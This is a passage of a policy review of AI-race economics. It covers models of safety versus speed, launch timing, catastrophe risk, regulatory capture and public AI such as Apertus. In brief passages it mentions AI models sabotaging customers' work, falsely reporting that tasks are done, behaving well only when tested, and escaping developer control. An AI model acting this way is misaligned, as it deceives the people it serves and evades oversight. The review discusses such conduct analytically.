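The risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five when μ and enmity (*e*) both equal 1. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk is zero, but the risk for five teams is still 60 per cent. Teams take fewer precautions in a large field because each one rarely wins, so its own lack of precautions rarely causes the disaster.

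Knowing one another's capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because the leading team cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close behind. With two bitter rivals and μ, the importance of capability, set at 1, this knowledge raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. If capability matters a lot (μ = 5) and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

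The results depend heavily on enmity, and a company seems unlikely to rate a competitor's success nearly as bad as a disaster that destroyed them both, though governments at war might. With three teams and μ = 1, any enmity below a third removes the danger completely. The race also ends for everyone once one team finishes, while AI companies release new models every few months and keep overtaking one another.

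### The number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds safety spending to the simple contest. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

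They also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative. The firms race anyway, much as the three firms in the simple contest do. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. She and her colleagues think this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in AI.

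The assumption of a fixed pool of resources is doubtful, because a new developer usually brings new investors and data centres rather than just taking a share of what the others had. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety.

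Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* starts from physicists' fear in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. That danger depended on the most powerful bomb, so a second, weaker one would not have increased it. In his model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but a catastrophe follows if any player passes an unknown threshold. The risk is highest with two players, as long as the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and additional players make everyone more careful.

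The simple contest can show why the two results differ. In the left column of risks below, every firm's speed adds to the danger, as before, while in the right column only the fastest firm's speed does. V/L is 0.2 throughout.

| Number of firms | Risk if all speeds add up | Risk if only the fastest firm counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 16% | 3.2% |

In each case a firm slows down as the field grows, because a small increase in speed is less likely to decide the winner when there are many rivals. But when the risk depends on the firms' combined speed, the extra firms outweigh the slowing. The effect of another developer therefore depends on the source of the danger. The left-hand column is closer to the truth if every laboratory's experiments carry their own chance of an accident, and the right-hand column is closer if the danger lies in somebody building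 a sufficiently powerful model.

The lower figures on the right describe only the safest stable outcome. Any higher speed is also stable if all the firms share it, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose ground without reducing the danger. Polborn finds the same in his model, where total recklessness is always one possible outcome. He also finds that only the least cautious player's preferences matter, since the others relax their restrictions to keep up, however much they fear a catastrophe.

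### Launching too early and launching too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms deciding when to release a product that may be unsafe. Each can launch immediately or spend a first period testing. The firm that launches first keeps more than half of the market later, because it collects user data and customers find switching inconvenient.

The numbers in this example are invented. If the technology is safe, the whole market earns $100 million in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is unsafe, and an untested launch would then bring $1 billion in liability. A test would certainly reveal the problem but takes the whole first period. The two firms' products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. If only one firm launches in the first period, it keeps 70 per cent of the market in the second.

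If both firms test their products before launching, each expects to earn $45 million. A firm that launches immediately while its rival tests can expect $53 million, losing $10 million on average in the first period and making $63 million in the second, while its rival gets $27 million. If both launch immediately, each gets $40 million. Launching immediately pays more whatever the rival does, so both firms release untested products and earn less than if both had tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It becomes more likely as the first mover's advantage grows and as the two technologies become more alike. Sometimes each firm launches early only from fear of missing out, because it expects the other to launch early.

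Competition can also delay a product for too long. Suppose now that tests provide no information, the risk is 15 per cent and the first mover keeps only 52 per cent of the market. If both firms launched, each would expect to make $10 million. But a firm that waits for its rival to launch learns whether the technology is safe without taking the risk itself, and expects to make $41 million. A firm that launches while its rival waits expects to lose $21 million, so neither launches. According to Choi and colleagues, a market can go from releasing too early to releasing too late as the risk rises. At still higher risk, neither firm would launch early even if the two decided together.

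This result is about firms' profits. When the harm to society is large, it may be better for everyone if neither firm launches before testing. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and end the harm. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice much better than an AI model whose weights criminals have copied, or one that has escaped its developer's control.

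### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

None of these models quantifies how much competition speeds up developers. Gan (2026) tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He studies what he calls the takeoff period, from the first model that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, each laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Going more slowly gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means living with dangerous models for longer.

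Three competing laboratories get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A common rule holding all three to the same research share, set at the level that is best for them jointly, would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the probability to 6 per cent.

The gap comes from how much safety a laboratory demands before it will accept another month's delay. Under the common rule, a month is worth waiting if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least *r*, the monthly rate at which laboratories discount future profits. A competing laboratory demands:

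**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

*N* is the number of laboratories, π is the prize's share of their total potential gain, and κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent, π at a half and κ at 7.5 per cent. At that value of κ, a year's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. For three laboratories the formula gives 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month, which is 33 times what the common rule requires. The first term is three times *r* because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds (the hazard externality), and the second term comes from the contest for the prize.

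The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement from removing both. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33 per cent, which leaves 39 per cent of the improvement for the contest. Gan averages the two shares to get 65 per cent. The two causes multiply each other, so in his main case removing either one achieves most of the improvement from removing both.

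These numbers rest on assumptions more than on evidence. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, and then picks the value of κ that would lead them to do so. He therefore attributes to the contest whatever speed the other causes can't explain. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share drops to 44 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes the laboratories race as fast as he assumes. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though these aren't conditional on such a fast takeoff.

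The 69 months also involve a near halt to capability research, because the common rule would allow it only 0.06 per cent of computing power. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year is easier to imagine, and it would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent.

Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more competitors mean more danger, though in his model new laboratories bring their own computing power. Two laboratories would take nearly 28 months and run a 53 per cent risk, while four or five would take under 15 months and run an 81 per cent risk. The share of computing power that goes to capability research rises from 11 per cent with two laboratories to 50 per cent with three and 95 per cent with four. Because one extra competitor changes the results so much, the model is better evidence about the direction of the effect than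 about its size.

### Does danger end the race?

Many people expect that developers would stop voluntarily if the danger were great enough. The models' results conflict most directly on this question.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that danger makes no difference to whether competing developers deploy AGI. In a simplified version of his argument, a successful AGI is worth $100 billion to whoever deploys it first and nothing to anyone else, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it causes a disaster costing each developer $1 trillion. A developer that deploys first expects to lose $230 billion (a $70 billion expected gain less a $300 billion expected loss from disaster). If it holds back and its rival deploys, it expects to lose $300 billion. Deploying is therefore better by $70 billion, and this would still be true if the disaster were ten times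 as costly, because a developer loses the same amount whoever causes it. Tan concludes that greater danger only widens the range of cases in which developers deploy against their own interest. He doesn't expect smaller disasters to stop them either.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Several heads of AI companies had backed calls for a slower pace that month, and Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without being forced to. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. There is no risk as long as the leading firm's AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

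A year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate α, and a rival's year of progress lowers it at a rate β. Let g be the pace that safety can match, as a fraction of full speed, and suppose the chance of disaster is the same however far the leader has gone past the safe level. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). The firms race if the annual risk of disaster is smaller than this. A firm whose rival will race anyway gives up more by holding back, (1 − g)α, because it also loses ground. If the annual risk is greater than (1 − g)α, a leading firm does better to slow down for a while even though its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

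With the invented values α = 20 per cent, β = 15 per cent and *g* = 0.5, the firms race if the annual risk is below 2.5 per cent, and they can't both keep racing forever if it is above 10 per cent. Between those levels, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms both make restraint more likely.

The disagreement is about what a developer achieves by holding back. In Tan's model, holding back achieves nothing because the rival deploys anyway and brings the same danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader alone sets the level of danger, so the risk stops growing when the leader pauses, and the rival may stop once it has caught up. Tan also mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which developers choose before the race begins and can cooperate if the danger is large enough. In the simple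 contest, which falls between the two views, a larger loss lowers the risk in proportion, but never to zero.

Both arguments rest on doubtful assumptions. Tan assumes that the second-placed developer gets nothing, but several AI companies now sell competing models and the lead has changed hands. Fudenberg and Koh assume that there are only two firms and that both know exactly how dangerous each step is. With five developers close together, a leader that paused would soon lose its lead, and firms that disagreed about the danger would disagree about when to stop. Tan's assumption that somebody else will go ahead seems closer to the truth for the present AI industry, at least until developers can check what their rivals are doing.

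Experiments with people also provide a little evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The researchers varied the maximum risk across three versions to see whether players responded to the danger or to their place in the race. They found that falling behind drove players toward unsafe development. The risk fell on the player who took it, so the result concerns the effect of competition, not the hazard externality. It also slightly complicates Dafoe's account, which implies that a developer far enough behind should feel less pressure.

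### What the modellers would do

The proposed remedies differ as much as the models. Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to merge and to trust one another more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also favour consolidation in some circumstances, and Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. They think a cautious public project could also make private developers more careful. But if Polborn's earlier model is right, merging five developers into two would increase the danger, and only a merger into one would remove it.

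Another approach is to make winning less valuable. Tan suggests that the winner share the prize with the losers. Choi and colleagues would reduce the advantages of moving first, but they doubt that governments have good ways to do this. Their fallback is to regulate risky releases directly. Gan finds that if all laboratories immediately published every finding about capabilities, they would slow to the pace of the common rule because nobody could get ahead. He admits that real publication comes with delays, leaves some research secret and helps foreign rivals.

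Liability would make firms pay for the harm they cause. Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm's incentives match society's when it pays D/(1 + C), where *D* is the total harm and *C* is what consumers gain for each dollar of profit. If consumers gain $4 for every $1 the firm earns, the firm should pay a fifth of the harm because it receives a fifth of the benefit. In a market with two firms, this would correct only their joint incentives, and each would still want to get ahead of the other. Tan would set liability much higher, at the full cost to both players. No company could pay for a disaster larger than its own value, and a big enough disaster would leave no court to order payment. Tan thinks liability would still deter developers, since they can't tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable.

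The models also differ on openness. Armstrong and colleagues find it dangerous for teams to know how close their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh worry about secrecy, because a firm that can hide a new AI model until release can build up a lead before anyone responds. They want outside evaluators to report on what developers have built internally. Their *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies a race in which a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm quickly learns that the other has stopped, it gains little by holding out, and this limits how far both will go. The conclusions differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and can't respond to what they see.

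UChicago Harris reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that if one firm convincingly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Gan's model of three laboratories is less encouraging. When one laboratory almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If the prize were small compared with the rest of a laboratory's value, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

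Increasing safety work without limiting speed has a similar weakness in Gan's model. If every laboratory raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the competing laboratories would also raise their capability research, to 75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 54 per cent. He therefore expects that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, will not slow the race.

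## The case for competition without utility regulation

Some people who agree that AI developers are racing think the race has made AI safer. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has also pushed companies to get better at alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Other defenders of competition expect regulation to protect the biggest AI companies from smaller rivals.

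### Whether rivalry rewards safety

Rinehart's evidence comes from Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic developed. In Petri, one AI model holds realistic conversations with another and tries to bring out deception, sabotage, flattery, help with misuse and similar behaviour. A separate model then scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said this gave his team, for the first time, a measure they could work to improve, though not a perfect one. During 2025 misalignment scores fell sharply even as models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made significant progress, but Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether".

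He says little about why competition would have this effect. The most likely reason is that a reliable model is a better product. A bank that lets a model work on its accounts needs the model to follow instructions and report its mistakes, so a developer whose model does both can win the bank's business.

The scores are decent evidence that three large developers' models behaved better by the end of 2025, but weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. xAI sold models in the same market without matching the others' progress. A score also becomes less informative when developers train toward it, because a model can learn to behave well only in tests. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which built Petri, has less confidence in the market than Rinehart does. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes him as writing that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom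 and make the risk of serious harm more acute.

Rinehart's other argument comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that society often learns which precautions work only after trying them. Wildavsky therefore preferred resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and correct mistakes, to anticipation, the prevention of harm before it happens. On this view, each correction makes the next one easier, and halting development because the next step might be dangerous also keeps people from learning how to manage the danger.

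This conflicts with some formal models of the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge grows steadily whatever the firms do, so a pause gives it time to catch up. If Wildavsky is right, much of that knowledge comes from building and testing new systems, and a pause would delay safety too. But Wildavsky's approach depends on surviving each mistake. Rinehart himself is not sure that the good trend of 2025 will continue with much more capable models, citing Anthropic's Mythos as a reason for doubt.

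### Protecting the buyer and protecting everyone else

Buyers care more about some of the behaviors Petri tests than others. If a coding tool sabotages a customer's work or falsely reports that it has finished, the customer suffers the loss and will pay to avoid it. But many customers may prefer a model that flatters them, and in cases of misuse, the customer asks for the help and someone else is harmed.

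Suppose a developer has a million subscribers who each pay $200 a year, and it is considering two improvements that cost $3 million each. The first stops its model from deleting users' files. This keeps 2 per cent of subscribers from leaving, which is worth $4 million, so the developer goes ahead. The second stops the model from helping criminals break into hospitals, which would spare the hospitals $50 million in expected losses. But it also makes the model refuse some innocent requests, which drives away half a per cent of subscribers and costs the developer another $1 million. The developer would lose $4 million by protecting the hospitals, and its customers have given it no reason to do so.

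This is the best reply to Rinehart, and it holds even if his evidence is right. Competition may well have made models more honest with the people who pay for them. Defenders of competition can answer that banks and other large customers don't want a supplier that causes scandals, and that the hospitals could sue. Both would help somewhat, but a hospital often can't tell which model a criminal used, so it may not know whom to sue.

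The telephone industry shows that competing companies can protect outsiders when the law requires it. In *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, Lawrence, the policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, pointed out in 2024 that the three main American mobile networks together handle thousands of police requests a day. Smaller networks handle them too. Congress wrote detailed statutes on what the police may ask for and how, and both companies and police forces hired staff to handle the requests. This counts against the idea that only a monopoly can be kept secure. It also counts against relying on customers to protect outsiders, since few would choose a network because it helps the police with wiretaps.

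None of this supports utility regulation in particular, because equal treatment for start-ups would not protect the hospitals either. A common rule on misuse would protect them, and a government could adopt one without controlling prices or breaking up any company.

### Regulatory capture

Opponents of utility rules also distrust the regulator, for reasons the economist George Stigler set out in his classic *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. An industry may seek subsidies from government, limits on new competitors, obstacles for substitute products (as when butter producers sought curbs on margarine) and official support for higher prices.

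Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. If a rule lets four companies charge 20 million customers an extra $5 a year, each customer loses too little to bother writing to Congress, while each company gains $25 million a year and can afford a team of lobbyists. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned them, and where railways mostly carried long-distance freight and so faced less competition from trucks. Later critics usually cite the airline regulator, which kept out new national carriers for decades.

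Econlib, an economics website, applies this reasoning to OpenAI. The company can protect its profits by constantly improving ChatGPT, which is expensive, or by persuading government to reduce the number of firms entering the market. Altman told a congressional hearing that he favoured an agency to license AI.

A sincere campaign for safety can also protect large companies from competition. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, explains this with the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the bans closed their legal competitors. In AI, researchers who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists and the leading developers the bootleggers. According to Fortune (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen drew the same comparison and said that big companies wanted "a government-protected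 cartel".

Compliance costs can also weigh more heavily on small companies. An audit that costs $5 million takes 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes this point and notes that liability grows with what a product does. (The conservative columnist Erick Erickson says that Claude wrote the article, with a few edits from him.) Liability would be easier on small companies in ordinary cases, but a start-up could pay even less of the cost of a disaster than Google could.

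Advocates of utility regulation can answer the capture objection well for some of their rules and poorly for others. The industries Stigler described wanted protection from competitors, but a ban on favouring affiliated companies or an order to sell a cloud business would take away something large AI companies value. Amazon, for example, seems unlikely to lobby for such an order. Narechania and Sitaraman also expect AI companies to gain political influence if regulation is delayed, so the risk of capture can be a reason to write rules early.

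Jayapal's federal charters are much more exposed to capture. A developer worth $1 billion would need the approval of Congress, where its established rivals already have lobbyists. Even the draft neutrality law is somewhat exposed, because firms of every size would bear the cost of its publication duties. A law clear enough to leave officials little to decide would help. Exempting small firms would also help, but lobbyists would then fight over the threshold, a problem the draft avoids by covering the whole sector.

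### Calls to slow down

The charge of capture became more specific in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Amodei also wanted a waiver from American antitrust law so that developers could coordinate. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused them of trying to "form a cartel".

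Cory Doctorow, a writer and campaigner against technology monopolies, made a fuller version of the charge in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026). He argues that customers can easily switch between chatbots. A developer spends billions on a model and hopes to earn the money back, but customers leave when a rival soon releases a better one, and the developer has to spend billions again. The companies could escape this by agreeing not to compete, but that would be illegal and would leave the market to downloadable Chinese models, which he puts about four months behind. Doctorow thinks warnings about superintelligence solve both problems, because a government that accepts that the danger is extreme can excuse an agreement to slow down and ban the Chinese models.

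He offers no direct evidence that the warnings are insincere, but he cites past collusion among technology companies, such as secret promises not to recruit one another's engineers. His premise about switching is also disputed. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* agrees with him about capture but reports that businesses building on large models complain of high switching costs. If those customers can't easily switch, developers have less need for a pact, and utility advocates have a stronger case for making switching easier.

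The same suspicion of large AI companies exists on the political right. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz run a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), they called bad government policy the greatest threat to small technology companies. They decided to back Trump that same month, as Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) recounts. Doctorow, who comes from the left, agrees with them only in part. They want government to leave start-ups alone, while he wants it to enforce antitrust law against the largest companies and has long campaigned for interoperability rules.

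Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, has raised a similar concern. He is proud to back Anthropic but warned that the rules it and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His warning is somewhat more credible because he stands to profit if Anthropic does, though he also invests in other technology companies.

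These critics are probably right that a joint slowdown would be profitable, but people who believe in a race to the bottom predict the same thing. In the earlier example of two developers, a rule that made both test in full would also have raised their profits. We would expect higher profits from both an honest safety agreement and a cartel, so they aren't evidence of which one Amodei is proposing. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) makes the related point that the proposal may be sincere and still strategically useful to the leading laboratories.

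Critics quoted in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) fear that a slowdown would entrench the leading companies just as many others are trying to catch up. Whether it would do so depends on its terms. A freeze on all development would entrench the leaders, as would a licence that only large companies could afford. But a limit on only the most capable models would hold back the leaders while others closed the gap. Developers who wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to accept such a limit.

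Opponents of the companies' plan can still support regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that none is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to decide what the regulation should be. Karpf likewise supports rules that change the companies' incentives but objects to letting the current leader of the race write them.

### Regulating a fast-moving industry

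Lawrence points out that OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years, while telephone networks get a major upgrade once or twice a decade. This comparison gives some support to the objection that AI changes too quickly for regulation. Such speed is a problem for service rules as well as for cost-based prices. If an official had defined good service in 2023 as quick and accurate answers to questions, that definition would have been no use for regulating a model that works alone for a day.

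Sacks adds that an AI agency would create long queues for model approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. He called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. The writer who reported this in Fortune (2026) disagreed, arguing that many industries do well under safety regulation.

The argument about speed is strong against price control and approval before release, but much weaker against a ban on discrimination. A regulator can require a developer to offer comparable customers the same terms without knowing what next year's model will do. Lawrence's own history of the telephone supports the utility advocates on this point. The Bell System, which dominated American telephony, stopped customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines until courts and regulators intervened, most famously in the *Carterfone*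 decision of 1968. The number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and the new openness led to the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem.

He draws a different lesson from the networks themselves. Building a mobile network costs billions, yet several companies compete, and he credits their regular upgrades to that rivalry rather than to any rule that made them share facilities. Government could apply both lessons to AI by letting developers compete to build models while stopping them from shutting out the applications that depend on those models.

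### Competition for the market

The economist Harold Demsetz argued in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968) that even a natural monopoly may not need a price regulator, because companies can compete for the right to be the only supplier. His example was car number plates, which he assumed one firm could make more cheaply than several.

Suppose a state needs a million license plates a year, and a single factory can make them for $3 each, including a normal profit. If one company took over the market, it might charge $8. But if the state auctions the contract to whoever offers drivers the lowest price, a bid of $8 will lose to a bid of $7, and bidding will continue until the price is close to $3. Only one factory makes the plates, but drivers pay roughly what they would in a competitive market, and no official has to study the factory's costs.

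Demsetz's argument requires that rival bidders can buy what they need on the open market and can't easily collude. He also set aside the problem of equipment that lasts for decades. Number plates suit an auction well because the state can hold a new auction every year. Oliver Williamson (1976) studied a cable television franchise in Oakland, California, where the winning bidder later renegotiated its terms. Once a company has laid the cables, a city can't easily replace it, and supervising the contract starts to look much like regulation.

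Whenever a new AI model comes out, customers decide whether to switch developers. This works something like Demsetz's auction, although nobody actually auctions the right to be America's AI developer. Such switching has already changed which developer leads in business sales. Demsetz would probably see little need for price control in such a market.

Demsetz's conditions, however, support the case for utility rules for the cloud. A new developer needs to rent chips and cloud computing, and the big cloud companies that supply them have stakes in developers already in the market. In the case the FTC found, a start-up waited for scarce chips while its supplier's partner went ahead. Demsetz assumed an open market for inputs, which the start-up did not have. A neutrality rule for the cloud would help to restore that market, so someone could accept his whole argument about models and still want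 utility rules for the cloud.

AI developers also compete differently from Demsetz's bidders. A company that wants the number plate contract has to lower its price, which passes most of the gain to drivers. An AI developer can win customers by lowering its price, but also by releasing a model sooner, with less testing.

### The choice before Congress

In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, Daniel Castro describes two coalitions that could shape American law after the November 2026 elections. One coalition would unite progressive Democrats and populist Republicans, who both distrust large technology companies. They might agree on pauses in AI development, bans on new data centres, heavy taxes on AI companies and broad regulation of safety and competition. Castro fears that these policies would hold back American companies and limit the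 economic gains from AI.

Castro prefers a coalition of pragmatists from both parties. It would spend more on safety research, support a federal centre for AI standards, remove barriers to scientific experiments and speed up the use of AI in health care, education and transport. Besides retraining workers who lose their jobs, he would help businesses redesign jobs and adopt robots.

Utility advocates would dispute where Castro's division into two coalitions places them. Sitaraman argues that lawmakers often used utility rules to build an industry faster, and Ramzanali and Wheeler argue that neutrality helps start-ups innovate. A member of Congress could support both equal access to models and rapid adoption of AI, a combination that fits poorly into either coalition. The programme Castro prefers would make data centres pay their fair share of electricity costs, which is largely a job for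 the state commissions that regulate electricity companies.

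## The case for public ownership and public provision

A regulator can stop a company from doing harm, but it can rarely make the company build something it doesn't want to. People who want government to own or run part of the AI supply chain usually begin their case with this limit. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for public investment in AI, argues that regulation lets a society slow AI development but not direct it. It adds that technology companies often leave a regulated market rather than change their plans, as Meta did when it withheld a model from the European Union.

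A government could run an AI service that competes with private ones, own shares in private AI companies, or run the whole service itself, as some cities do with electricity. These options would affect the market quite differently.

### A public competitor

A public option for AI could cover one layer of the supply chain or several. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Pascal proposed that the federal government build its own data centres and cloud, organise its data for training models, and hire the staff to do the work. They would combine this with utility rules for private companies.

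The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders also favour a public option, which they describe in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* as a "competitive baseline" that private products would have to match or beat. Suppose private developers charge $15 for an amount of model use that costs them $6 to supply. If a public laboratory sells something similar for $7, the private developers have to cut their prices or offer a better model. This avoids most of the difficulties of rate regulation, because no official has to work out a fair price for each company. Sitaraman and Pascal think even a public system reserved for government work would add some competition, because an agency that can do a job itself can turn down an expensive contract.

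A public option would do less for safety. Customers who won't pay a private developer to protect hospitals from criminals have no more reason to choose a public model that protects hospitals. The Public AI Network suggests that public developers could work out careful practices that private developers then adopt or that governments make compulsory. This seems useful, but people who don't use the model would get most of their protection from the government requirement.

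### Switzerland's Apertus

The best working example of a public model is Apertus. Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the national supercomputing centre and released the first version in September 2025. Training the largest model on Alps, the centre's supercomputer, took more than 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip) over about three months, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026).

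Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can also interpret images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists a core team of 23 people and many other contributors. The project had an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours and used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as a one-gigawatt data centre would use in five hours. The wider programme began with over 10 million GPU-hours and has 20 million Swiss francs from the body that funds the two universities, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*.

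These are small sums by the standards of the leading developers. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the computing for Apertus 1.5 would cost $27 million, which is what Anthropic pays SpaceX for about sixteen hours' use of Colossus 1.

Apertus is nevertheless in use. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with it, and that journalists in Basel use it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions. Both run the model themselves, so no supplier could cut them off at five days' notice, as Anthropic did to Windsurf. A model that anyone can download therefore gives users some of the protection that a duty to serve is meant to provide.

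But Apertus puts little pressure on the leading developers. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, says the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models with published training data and code still trail models whose developers publish only the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Businesses can already download stronger Chinese models for free, so Apertus does little to raise the quality of what is freely available. It mainly offers open training data and published methods, which matter a good deal to a government office but less to a programmer choosing a coding tool.

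### American programmes

The American programmes that Sitaraman and Pascal examined in 2024 were less public than Apertus. The National AI Research Resource, then a pilot, gave researchers and teachers access to computing power and data, but depended on the dominant AI companies for much of it. A contractor developed and operated the Pentagon's platform for building military AI, which ran on a private cloud. The Department of Energy planned to use its own supercomputers and scientists for its FASST initiative, though probably with private partners too. The president's budget requested $455 million for FASST, which is about what Anthropic now pays for Colossus 1 every eleven days.

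Programmes like these can help a university laboratory that couldn't otherwise afford to train a model. But they do little to reduce cloud companies' power if those companies supply the computers. Sitaraman and Pascal therefore call them steps in the right direction that fall short of public capacity.

### Half the shares

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to own a half stake in the leading AI companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that developers trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations without paying the people who wrote them, and that the public should therefore share the wealth and have a say in how the companies behave. One precedent he cites is Alaska, which put part of its oil revenue into a fund fifty years ago and pays every resident an annual dividend.

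The bill Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026 would impose a tax payable in new shares, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, leaving its existing owners with half the company. If it later gave employees 10 new shares, it would have to give the fund 10 more.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, AI chips, large models or advanced robotics. According to a summary, companies that also have other businesses would have to split them off within 90 days. This split differs from Jayapal's. Google would have to separate Gemini from its search engine, but it could presumably keep Gemini together with its AI chips and data centres, since these all count as AI, so a cloud company would still have a motive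 to favour its own models.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on each company's board. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when doing so reduced profits.

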